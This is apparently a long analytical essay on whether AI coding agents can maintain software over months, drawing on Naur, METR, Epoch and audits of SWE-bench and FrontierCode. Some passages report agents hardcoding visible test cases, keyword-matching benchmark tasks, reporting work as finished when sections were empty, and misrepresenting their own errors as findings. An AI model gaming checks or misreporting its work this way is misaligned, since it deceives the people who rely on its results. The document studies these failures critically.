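Gorman's post gives no figures for how many projects he has looked at or how often they failed. Mutation testing measures a program's tests, so a poor result means that faults could go unnoticed, but the program might still be correct. "Didn't work" is also a blunt description of a program with thousands of functions, some of which may work well. Gorman also says there are good reasons to believe nobody will ever achieve reliable long-run autonomy with this kind of technology. Failures in 2026 can't establish that, because earlier claims about what agents can't do have quickly gone out of date.

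A team can also block the crudest tricks. The harness can run hidden tests, stop the agent from editing existing tests, or do the mutation testing itself each night and send the results to another agent. Misunderstandings are harder to catch. If the agent misreads an ambiguous request, its new tests will contain the same mistake as its code, so they will pass. Human engineers also misread requests, but they are more likely to find out because they talk to the people who wanted the feature.

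### What documents leave out

The most influential argument about lost understanding comes from Naur (1985). *Programming as Theory Building* claims that the main product of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documents are by-products. Naur calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how the program corresponds to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.

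In one of his cases, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler to handle a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and advice from the original group. Several times they proposed additions that would have worked but would have spoiled the structure that made the compiler simple and powerful. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many shapeless additions had made it useless.

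Another case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group resolved easily.

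The compiler's decay fits two of the "laws" that the computer scientist Meir Lehman drew from studying large programs from the 1970s onwards. A program in use has to keep changing or it becomes less and less satisfactory, and it grows more complex as it changes unless somebody simplifies it. Lehman was describing software that people maintained, but agents could make the problem worse by changing code much faster than anyone simplifies it.

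According to Naur, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently. He considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. On this view, a program built by a Ralph loop dies at the end of every session, because the loop starts a new session for each task.

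The usual reply is that an agent can reread the code and design notes at any time, and can read a small program in full at the start of every session. Naur thought reading couldn't provide a theory of a program, because seeing how a new demand resembles an old one can't be reduced to rules, any more than recognising a face or a tune can. That was a reasonable objection to computers that followed explicit rules. But language models learn from examples and pick up many resemblances that nobody has written down as rules, so the objection doesn't show that they can't form a theory of a program by reading it. Naur's compiler story is harder to dismiss. The second group were capable people who could recognise such resemblances, and they still missed the point of a design they had in writing, but two anecdotes can't show how often this happens.

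A newcomer to a human team usually learns from colleagues who stay. Naur thinks this is essential, though he admits that similar problems are likely even when a team replaces its people gradually. A fresh session replaces the whole team at once. The agent can read that the team rejected a design, but it can't ask the person who rejected it whether the reason still holds.

Kwa and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much familiarity with a project helps. They gave a small set of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor four hours takes a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The agents were early models, and a newer one may well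 understand unfamiliar code faster. But the gap between contractors and maintainers doesn't depend on the model, and it suggests that a good deal of useful knowledge about a project is never written down in its files.

Although people cite Naur against agents, he recommends throwing away a dead program's code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which he thinks will probably produce a better program at no greater cost. This is close to the optimists' argument that bad code matters less when rewriting is cheap. But Naur assumes the new team will stay and maintain what it builds.

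### Learning on the job

An employee who stays also gets better at the work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks that language models lack this ability to improve and that it matters more than their intelligence. After probably more than a hundred hours of trying to build small language-model tools to help produce his podcast, he concluded that it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models. A model starts each session afresh, without the months of correction that make a new employee useful.

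TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) reports Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone. A child tries to play a piece and fails, and the teacher sends in a different child with written notes on what went wrong. However many children try, none of them becomes a musician. Naur had similarly compared how a new programmer acquires a program's theory to learning an instrument, where the student has to play under supervision.

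Coding agents can leave better notes than the saxophone student. One session can write a script that reproduces a bug, and the next can run it instead of interpreting a description. A session can also write tests that check whether the program follows its rules. Podcast production has few checks of this kind, so Patel's experience may apply less to software. He also used models from early 2025. Still, better records helped only modestly in the experiment by Zou and colleagues.

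Some of what an employee learns is also hard to put in a note. After a year at a company, a programmer knows which manager's "urgent" requests can wait and which requests usually turn out to mean something else. New models come out every few months and program better than the old ones, but they have no more information about the company. If AI developers found a reliable way for a model to keep learning from its work after release, most of this objection would disappear.

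### Bad code as an example to follow

Dex Horthy, who runs the developer-tools company HumanLayer, makes the most direct claim about agents left running for months. In *Dex Horthy*, a September 2026 interview article from the Agentic AI Foundation, he says that unattended agents still degrade a healthy codebase until nobody can maintain it. He bases this on a benchmark in which defects accumulated over successive changes, and on his company's experience with a codebase it eventually abandoned. He thinks very highly of agents on defined tasks such as debugging and writing tests.

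Agents do reread the code, as the reply to Naur says, but Horthy argues that they also copy the patterns they find in it. If an agent stores login data in an awkward place in one session, the agent in the next session treats that as the project's convention, and after twenty sessions the awkward choice has become the architecture. Tests catch few of these mistakes, which he calls "taste failures", because each new piece of code works.

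If he is right, the chance of an error grows as the project goes on. Suppose that at first 0.5% of changes leave an uncaught error, and that each change makes the code slightly more confusing, raising this rate by 2% of its current value. By the hundredth change the rate is about 3.5%, and the chance of getting through all hundred without an uncaught error is 21%, compared with 61% if the rate had stayed constant. Hamilton's finding that hazards fall during a task doesn't contradict this, because in METR's tests an agent hands over its code and never has to build on its own earlier shortcuts.

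Horthy has a commercial interest in the answer, since HumanLayer sells tools that keep engineers in charge of what agents build. His mechanism could also work in the agents' favour, because an agent that copies what it finds will copy good patterns from a well-kept codebase. A company could also have other agents simplify the day's code every night. Those agents would need to recognise a poor design in code that passes all its tests, and choose a better one without breaking anything customers rely on. When an engineer asks an agent to tidy up a particular file, the engineer has already recognised the poor design.

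## The view that it depends on how well the work can be checked

No test will stop those tidying agents from replacing a design with a worse one. Some people think cases like this decide the whole dispute. They expect agents to match or beat engineers where a program can check the work quickly, and to do worse than engineers where it can't. They think the length of a project matters less than the kind of feedback the agents get.

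Suppose the online shop gives an agent two jobs. One is to translate the shop's payment system into another programming language, which might take an engineer six months. The other is to decide how customers get back into their accounts after losing the phone that receives their login codes, which an engineer might settle in an afternoon. The agent may well do better at the translation, even though it is the longer job, because it can compare each reply from the new system with the old system's reply. It has nothing to compare the recovery rule with. If the rule is too strict, honest customers lose their accounts, and if it is too loose, thieves get in, but the shop may not find out for months.

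The formula for uncaught errors supports the same conclusion. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong and checks catch 99 errors in 100, it has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncaught error. If the checks catch only half the errors, the chance falls to 60% after 20 steps.

### How automatic checks help agents

Automatic checks help both when a developer trains the model and when the agent does the work. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good results, has driven much of the progress in coding. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, runs tests on each attempt, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so the developer can do this for an enormous number of tasks. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Software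 architecture has both problems. A team may need two years to learn whether a design was good, and by then the outcome also depends on who maintained the program and what customers asked for.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this view some indirect support. Epoch found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. It found no similar speed-up on another measure, WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on that kind of test, but it also had too little earlier data to be confident.

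Quick checks let an agent correct itself as it works. If a test takes 30 seconds, the agent can try 120 fixes in an hour. If judging a fix takes a month of customer data, it gets twelve tries a year, and the low price of each attempt hardly matters.

Slow feedback is a problem for engineers too, so it would make agents trail them only if engineers are better at choosing well the first time. They may be, because they have lived with the results of their earlier designs and can ask the customer-service team what people complain about. But a model has read about far more designs than any engineer has worked on, and only tests can settle which kind of experience helps more.

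### The parts of a project

A software project mixes work that a program can check with work that it can't.

| Part of the work | Example in the online shop | What can check it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting | Moving the payment system to another language | The old system's replies to the same requests | Seconds to hours |
| Conforming to a standard | Reading payment files in the banks' official format | An official test suite, if one exists | Seconds to hours |
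| New features | Keeping customers logged in for a month | Tests that somebody writes from the request | Minutes for a bug, weeks for a misread request |
| Architecture | Choosing where to store login sessions | Speed tests, and the difficulty of later changes | Months or years |
| What to build or drop | Refusing a fifth way to log in | Sales, complaints and running costs | Months, if ever |

New features are the hardest work to classify as checkable or not. An agent can easily test that a login lasts 30 days, but that test won't show that the person who requested it meant 30 days since the customer's last visit. The agent could ask, as an engineer would, but only if it notices that the request is ambiguous.

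Teams can measure some aspects of architecture, for example by counting how many files a typical change touches, since a tangled design usually forces people to edit many files. But an agent told to lower that number could put the whole program in one file. A measure that helps people notice bad design can therefore become unreliable when an agent optimises for it.

The evidence also covers some parts better than others. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because their designers need results they can mark mechanically as success or failure. High scores therefore mostly describe work near the top of the table. People usually have to grade the rest by hand, which is slow and limits researchers to a few tasks.

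### METR's tests of judgement

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on both kinds of work. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

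METR (2026) later continued the comparison by testing Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report that someone has to judge. It also used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which can be scored by time. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on tasks with checkable answers, and it relied mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

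The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks chosen because they are hard to score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's researchers scored the designs, which its staff did not consider useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of this kind, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which consists of arguments that already have ratings (METR, 2026).

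Designing an evaluation is fairly close to deciding what to build, because the designer has to work out what is worth measuring and how a model might cheat. Philosophy is further from software, but a reviewer comparing two architectures, like someone judging philosophy, has to recognise the better one without a test that settles the question.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that METR had few judgement tasks and mostly estimated how long people would need for the tasks in its new set. METR's staff also decided what counted as useful in their own specialty. A shop that wants a decent plan for its login page might be easier to satisfy than they were.

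### Real work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it.

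The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The visible failures gave the agent plenty of feedback, but it misunderstood what they meant.

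*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is good evidence that benchmarks miss something important about real work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not an employee's.

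Checkability can't explain the whole result, because no model met the standard even on the more clearly defined tasks. Epoch had also removed one basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate that step. If a test drops the tasks that agents have mastered, it's less surprising that they fail all the rest. Most of the work in the test also wasn't software engineering.

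OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits the pattern better. It reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In November the company added that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. But employees' tasks may also be less familiar to the model or depend on things nobody wrote down, so the gap can't be attributed to checkability alone.

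One set of OpenAI's figures fits this view poorly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents scored 79% at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. A team can time such software and compare its output with known answers, so it ought to be fairly easy to check. Either the agents lacked those checks, or some programming is difficult for them however good the feedback is.

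### Agents that pass the examples and fail the rest

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents do when they can check only part of what a customer wants. Each of the 25 jobs was to build or improve another agent, a program that uses a language model for a recurring task such as translating scientific papers. In ten jobs the coding agent started from scratch, in ten it added features to an existing agent, and in five it tried to raise an agent's score on a benchmark.

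For the first two kinds of job, the coding agent got written requirements and two example cases. It could submit versions of its program and get scores and feedback on those examples. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six hidden cases. These cases tested written requirements that the examples didn't cover, so a customer could fairly have expected the program to handle them.

The best coding agents averaged 19.1 out of 100 on the new programs and 31.6 on the added features. Eleven of the programs written from scratch scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written directly into its code. In a benchmark job, a coding agent made its program recognise familiar types of task by keyword and follow prepared instructions for them. The program gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost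 15.1 on the hidden ones.

This is a problem for the idea that good documents can replace an engineer's memory. The agents had the requirements in writing throughout, and they mostly satisfied the part they could test. Reading the code was also a poor substitute for running it. With the weakest model excluded, an AI reviewer gave an average of 44.2 to programs that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 to the others. One program that was supposed to document a codebase left four of its five required sections empty in every hidden case, but it passed all the automatic validity checks and reported that it had finished.

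The same study gives some reason to doubt how much feedback helps. In eight of ten feature jobs, one coding agent received feedback naming a requirement that its program broke, but the final version still broke it. In two other jobs, the researchers varied the number of examples. Going from none to two raised the average score by about 30 points in each job. Going from two to four made no real difference in one job, while in the other the score fell from 33.5 to 15.2, though the drop may be due to chance because each condition had only three runs.

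AI models drafted the tasks and graded much of the work, and the researchers reviewed the drafts. Results varied widely between repeated builds, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring about 33 twice and then 90 on the same job. That model was among the strongest in the study, but OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models that Epoch tested, so the scores will soon be out of date. The problem of models fitting a program to the cases they can see may last longer, because stronger models can also do that more skilfully.

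### Turning maintenance into checks

Optimists could accept all this and answer that companies should write more checks. Much maintenance suits that approach. Once somebody reproduces a reported bug, they can write a test for it. Updating a borrowed software library should not change the program's behaviour, so the existing tests still apply. Developers can test a security fix against the known attack it has to block. A company could even record a week of real requests and replay them after every change.

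Where such checks exist, the doubters' argument about lost understanding is also weaker. An agent porting the payment system only needs to notice that the new version rounds refunds up while the old one rounds them down, even if it doesn't know why the old one does so. A fresh session can find that difference as easily as the session that caused it. Sumner's port of Bun is the kind of project this view expects agents to do well.

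But these checks only protect behaviour that somebody has already chosen. When the shop introduces the extra login code, someone still has to decide which of the changed replies are correct. Making that decision is part of an engineer's job, although it may take an hour where writing the code would have taken a week.

Agents could write the checks instead, but that takes judgement too. No model designed an AI evaluation well enough for METR to use it. Testing a login page is much easier, so agents may manage most ordinary tests. But an agent's tests tend to reflect its expectations about what the program should do. Wang and colleagues told some coding agents to write extra test cases and run their programs from start to finish. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 in one job, which was within the usual variation between runs, and hardly changed in the other.

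Agents would change the profession even if they could do only the checkable work. If that work took four fifths of maintainers' time and agents did all of it, a company could maintain the same product with a fifth of its maintainers. But checkable work seldom arrives separately from the rest. The request to keep customers logged in for a month involves writing some easily tested code, choosing where to store sessions, and deciding how much risk from stolen phones the shop will accept. An agent that completes the whole request does all three, and the people who approve its work may notice only the code.

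### Whether judgement is improving too

If agents are improving at hard-to-score work as fast as at other work, they may only be temporarily behind on it. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In Epoch's tests, the best Claude model's score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while the best OpenAI model's stayed at 65%. Both changes are based on too few tasks to reveal much about the trend. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying that hard-to-score tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Naam argues that progress on real work is slow, citing the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete internally, which grew much less between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

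Some work that seems hard to check can also be made checkable. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) describes TasteVal, which P-Zero Research created to test whether AI can choose useful experiments. The AI proposes experiments, and the same coding agent carries out every proposal, so differences in programming skill don't affect the score. Across eight AI research tasks, Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with less than half the experimental resources. The researchers could check the choice of experiments, which sounds like a matter of taste, by running them and measuring the results.

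A software team could try something similar with architecture by building the shop's login system in two ways, having agents make the same fifty changes to each, and comparing the cost and the number of faults. Nobody would pay engineers to do that, but agents may soon be cheap enough. Somebody would still have to choose the fifty changes, and the comparison's usefulness would depend on how closely they resembled what customers and regulators later asked for.

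## Bug fixes and single changes: what high scores show

Most of those fifty changes would be small, such as a bug fix or an extra option on a form. Researchers have tested agents on small changes more than on anything else, and the best agents now score very well. A long project contains hundreds of such changes, so an agent that couldn't make them couldn't maintain one. Whether an agent that can make them is ready for a long project depends partly on what the tests count as success.

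### How SWE-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task starts with an issue, meaning a bug report or request, that an open-source project's programmers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change.

A program then runs two sets of hidden tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set catches regressions, because it passes on the old code and should still pass after the agent's changes. If the online shop had a bug that locked out customers with a plus sign in their email address, the first set would check that those customers could now log in, and the second would check that everyone else still could.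 The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The original set has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. More than half come from two of those projects, with 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, an algebra library (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Some problems were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests were too specific. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

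Scores on the Verified set rose quickly. In early 2025 the best models resolved 40% to 52% of the issues, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

### Faults in the tests

OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the Verified set by then. In February it published an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

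The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that only one way of writing the fix could pass. For example, one issue was a request to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The project's programmers had added a function called get_annotation in their fix, and the tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

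In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked the agent to do. For example, a SymPy function for finding roots had three faults, and the project fixed all three in one pull request. The benchmark's description covers only the third, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Faults like these should make agents look worse than they are, but the models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested one model from each of three companies, including itself, and every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django setting that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that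 the setting was probably added around version 4.1.

About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. An agent that scores 95.0% fails only 25, so it must pass at least about 57 problems that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have guessed what the tests required from the project's conventions, or it may have remembered the fix. Neither would help much with a new bug in the shop's private code, where the customer only wants the login to work.

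None of this invalidates the earlier progress. OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal when it was new, and the rise from about half the issues to about four fifths is too large to dismiss as luck. At the top of the range, however, a few extra points may reflect what a model saw in training more than how well it programs.

### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including 18 start-ups' private codebases. The tasks may take a professional hours or days, and often require changes to several files. GPT-5 had the highest score in September 2025, at 23.3%. Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

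A month later OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents then inspected the code and ran the tests for each, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

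The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks were broken mainly because their tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an agent could pass with an incomplete change. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' saved history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings for this reason.

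OpenAI had a stake in the audit's findings, since a competitor's model held the top score when OpenAI published it. But OpenAI had earlier found much the same faults in a benchmark it had created itself. Both benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix, after a conversation the agent doesn't see.

DeepSWE, from the start-up Datacurve, avoids that problem. Its creators wrote the 113 tasks themselves, based on 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages, and never submitted the solutions to those projects, according to Epoch AI. They also wrote a separate program for each task that tests what the finished software does, not how the agent built it. The agents work without internet access and attempt the full set four times.

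The tasks are also larger. Datacurve puts the average solution at 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70% when DeepSWE came out in May, sixteen points ahead of the next model. The leading models had been close together on SWE-bench Pro. Mercor's *DeepSWE*, an undated leaderboard page, lists a top score of 71.4%.

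Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and found that its checks accepted wrong changes 8% of the time and rejected correct ones 25% of the time. Datacurve had good reason to look for faults, because it was launching a rival benchmark and, as AI Engineer notes in an account of a company talk, sells training data for coding models. OpenAI's later audit supports the general complaint but can't confirm the percentages, because OpenAI counted broken tasks and Datacurve counted wrong verdicts.

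One small test suggests that agents do worse on private business software. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in code that the company licensed from other businesses, such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, which would be 31 successes in 80 runs. These tasks are more like the shop's work than a fix to an algebra library is, and the model can't have read the code online. But each task counts for ten percentage points, so a different ten might have produced a very different score.

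### Would a maintainer accept the change?

All these benchmarks depend mainly on tests, but a maintainer reviewing a pull request also reads the code. To find out how much difference that makes, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, a documentation generator; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the main comparison, METR sent them only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

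The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They could accept it or ask for revisions, and had to explain each refusal. METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

Reviewers evidently disagree about borderline code, and METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR recorded 50%. On that scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

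Some of the rejected code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes passed every test but broke something else or didn't properly fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than Anthropic's models.

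METR warns against treating this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. A human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The original fixes in the sample averaged only about 17 lines, and all five models are now more than a year old.

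METR also found that scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference became small and uncertain when METR included only models that led the field at their release. This is weak evidence that agents were learning to pass tests faster than to write acceptable code.

An unattended loop with the same tests and no other review would have kept the rejected half of the changes. A reviewing agent might catch many of them, but METR didn't test that.

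### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode as an automatic test meant to apply the maintainer's judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

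| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt if the agent chose different names |
| The rest of the program still works | The project's own build, style and regression checks |
| The agent's new tests are useful | They have to fail when run on the old code |
| The change stays within its scope | Limits on which files and how many lines it may touch |
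| The code is readable and fits the project | A language model compares it with the maintainers' written criteria |

The maintainers label some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for what it did well, including style and readability.

A task about warning messages shows what the tests alone would miss. The agent had to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest the old way. The user sees the same message, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

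The size of a change seems to matter less than these demands. FrontierCode's first version required smaller changes than DeepSWE, but agents scored lower on it. Opus 4.8 led at launch with 13.4% on its 50 hardest tasks. Fable 5 reached 29.3% the same month, although it scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of that difference arises because the 29.3% covers only the hardest third of FrontierCode, while the 95.0% covers all of SWE-bench Verified.

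Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the test more demanding in October. The reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program, the agent should also find and fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to about 28.

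In November Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. However, Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

It would be a mistake to read 49.1% as the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Because blocked solutions score zero,

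average score = (share of solutions that pass every blocker) × (average score of those solutions)

At least 49.1% of the solutions must therefore have passed. If the passing solutions averaged 80% of the available marks, the share that passed would be about 61%.

It's also unclear how a skilled engineer would score, because Cognition's launch results list only models. Its reviewers often found small errors in the fixes the projects had merged, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the project's own. Some merged human changes might therefore fail FrontierCode's blockers, just as METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the merged changes they saw. With a score of 49.1%, agents still fall well short of Cognition's standard, but engineers might too.

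Outsiders can't easily check the grading. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also rules out an audit like OpenAI's of SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they describe it in one place as accepting fewer wrong solutions than SWE-bench Pro and in another as making fewer errors of every kind than other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI labels *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info" and *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, including the results of checks for leaked answers and any hidden requirements in the tests.

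### What a single fix leaves out

Even a perfect grader would assess each change only once, because the next task starts from other people's code. If the agent printed half a warning the old way, it will never have to change the warning function a month later and find out why some lines are missing. FrontierCode's maintainers can penalise only the faults they predict will cause trouble. Benchmarks that carry the agent's code from one task to the next can measure some of that trouble directly.

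Much of the design behind a fix in an established project has also been settled by the project's developers, including where data goes, what each part is responsible for and which tests to keep. An agent can do well by following those decisions, even if it couldn't have made them. High scores on fixes are therefore useful evidence about adding a feature to a mature program whose design is still sound after many earlier changes.

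Other people have also done much of the work before the agent begins. A user noticed the bug and described it, and a maintainer decided it was worth fixing. SWE-bench includes only issues that the project had resolved, so each one has a known fix. Deng and colleagues also added enough information to each task to make sure an engineer could solve it. A real list of issues includes duplicates, complaints from users who misunderstood the documentation, and reports too vague to act on.

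Leaving this work out can also lower the agent's score. OpenAI notes that open-source fixes often result from long discussions between maintainers and contributors. An engineer on the project could ask what the reporter meant or whether to fix two related bugs at once. In the benchmark, the agent gets a short description and loses credit if it guesses wrong. An agent with a mediocre score might do better in a team that answers its questions.

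In 2025, MIT researcher Alex Gu told Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that benchmarks rarely reflected testing and maintenance. FrontierCode now grades the tests that agents write, and its tasks include security patches and performance work as well as bug fixes. But all these benchmarks are still designed on the assumption that the requested change should be made. An agent would score zero if it advised against the change, as an engineer might if asked to add the shop's fifth login method.

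## How long a single task agents can finish

Benchmarks of single changes measure the share of tasks an agent gets right. METR measures the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to one half. People who expect agents to take on month-long projects soon usually cite this measure. Researchers have also begun giving agents whole programs to build, which would take an engineer far longer than a typical bug fix.

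### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents.

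The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one engineer corrects the online shop's refund calculation in two hours and another takes eight, the human time is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average would be five.

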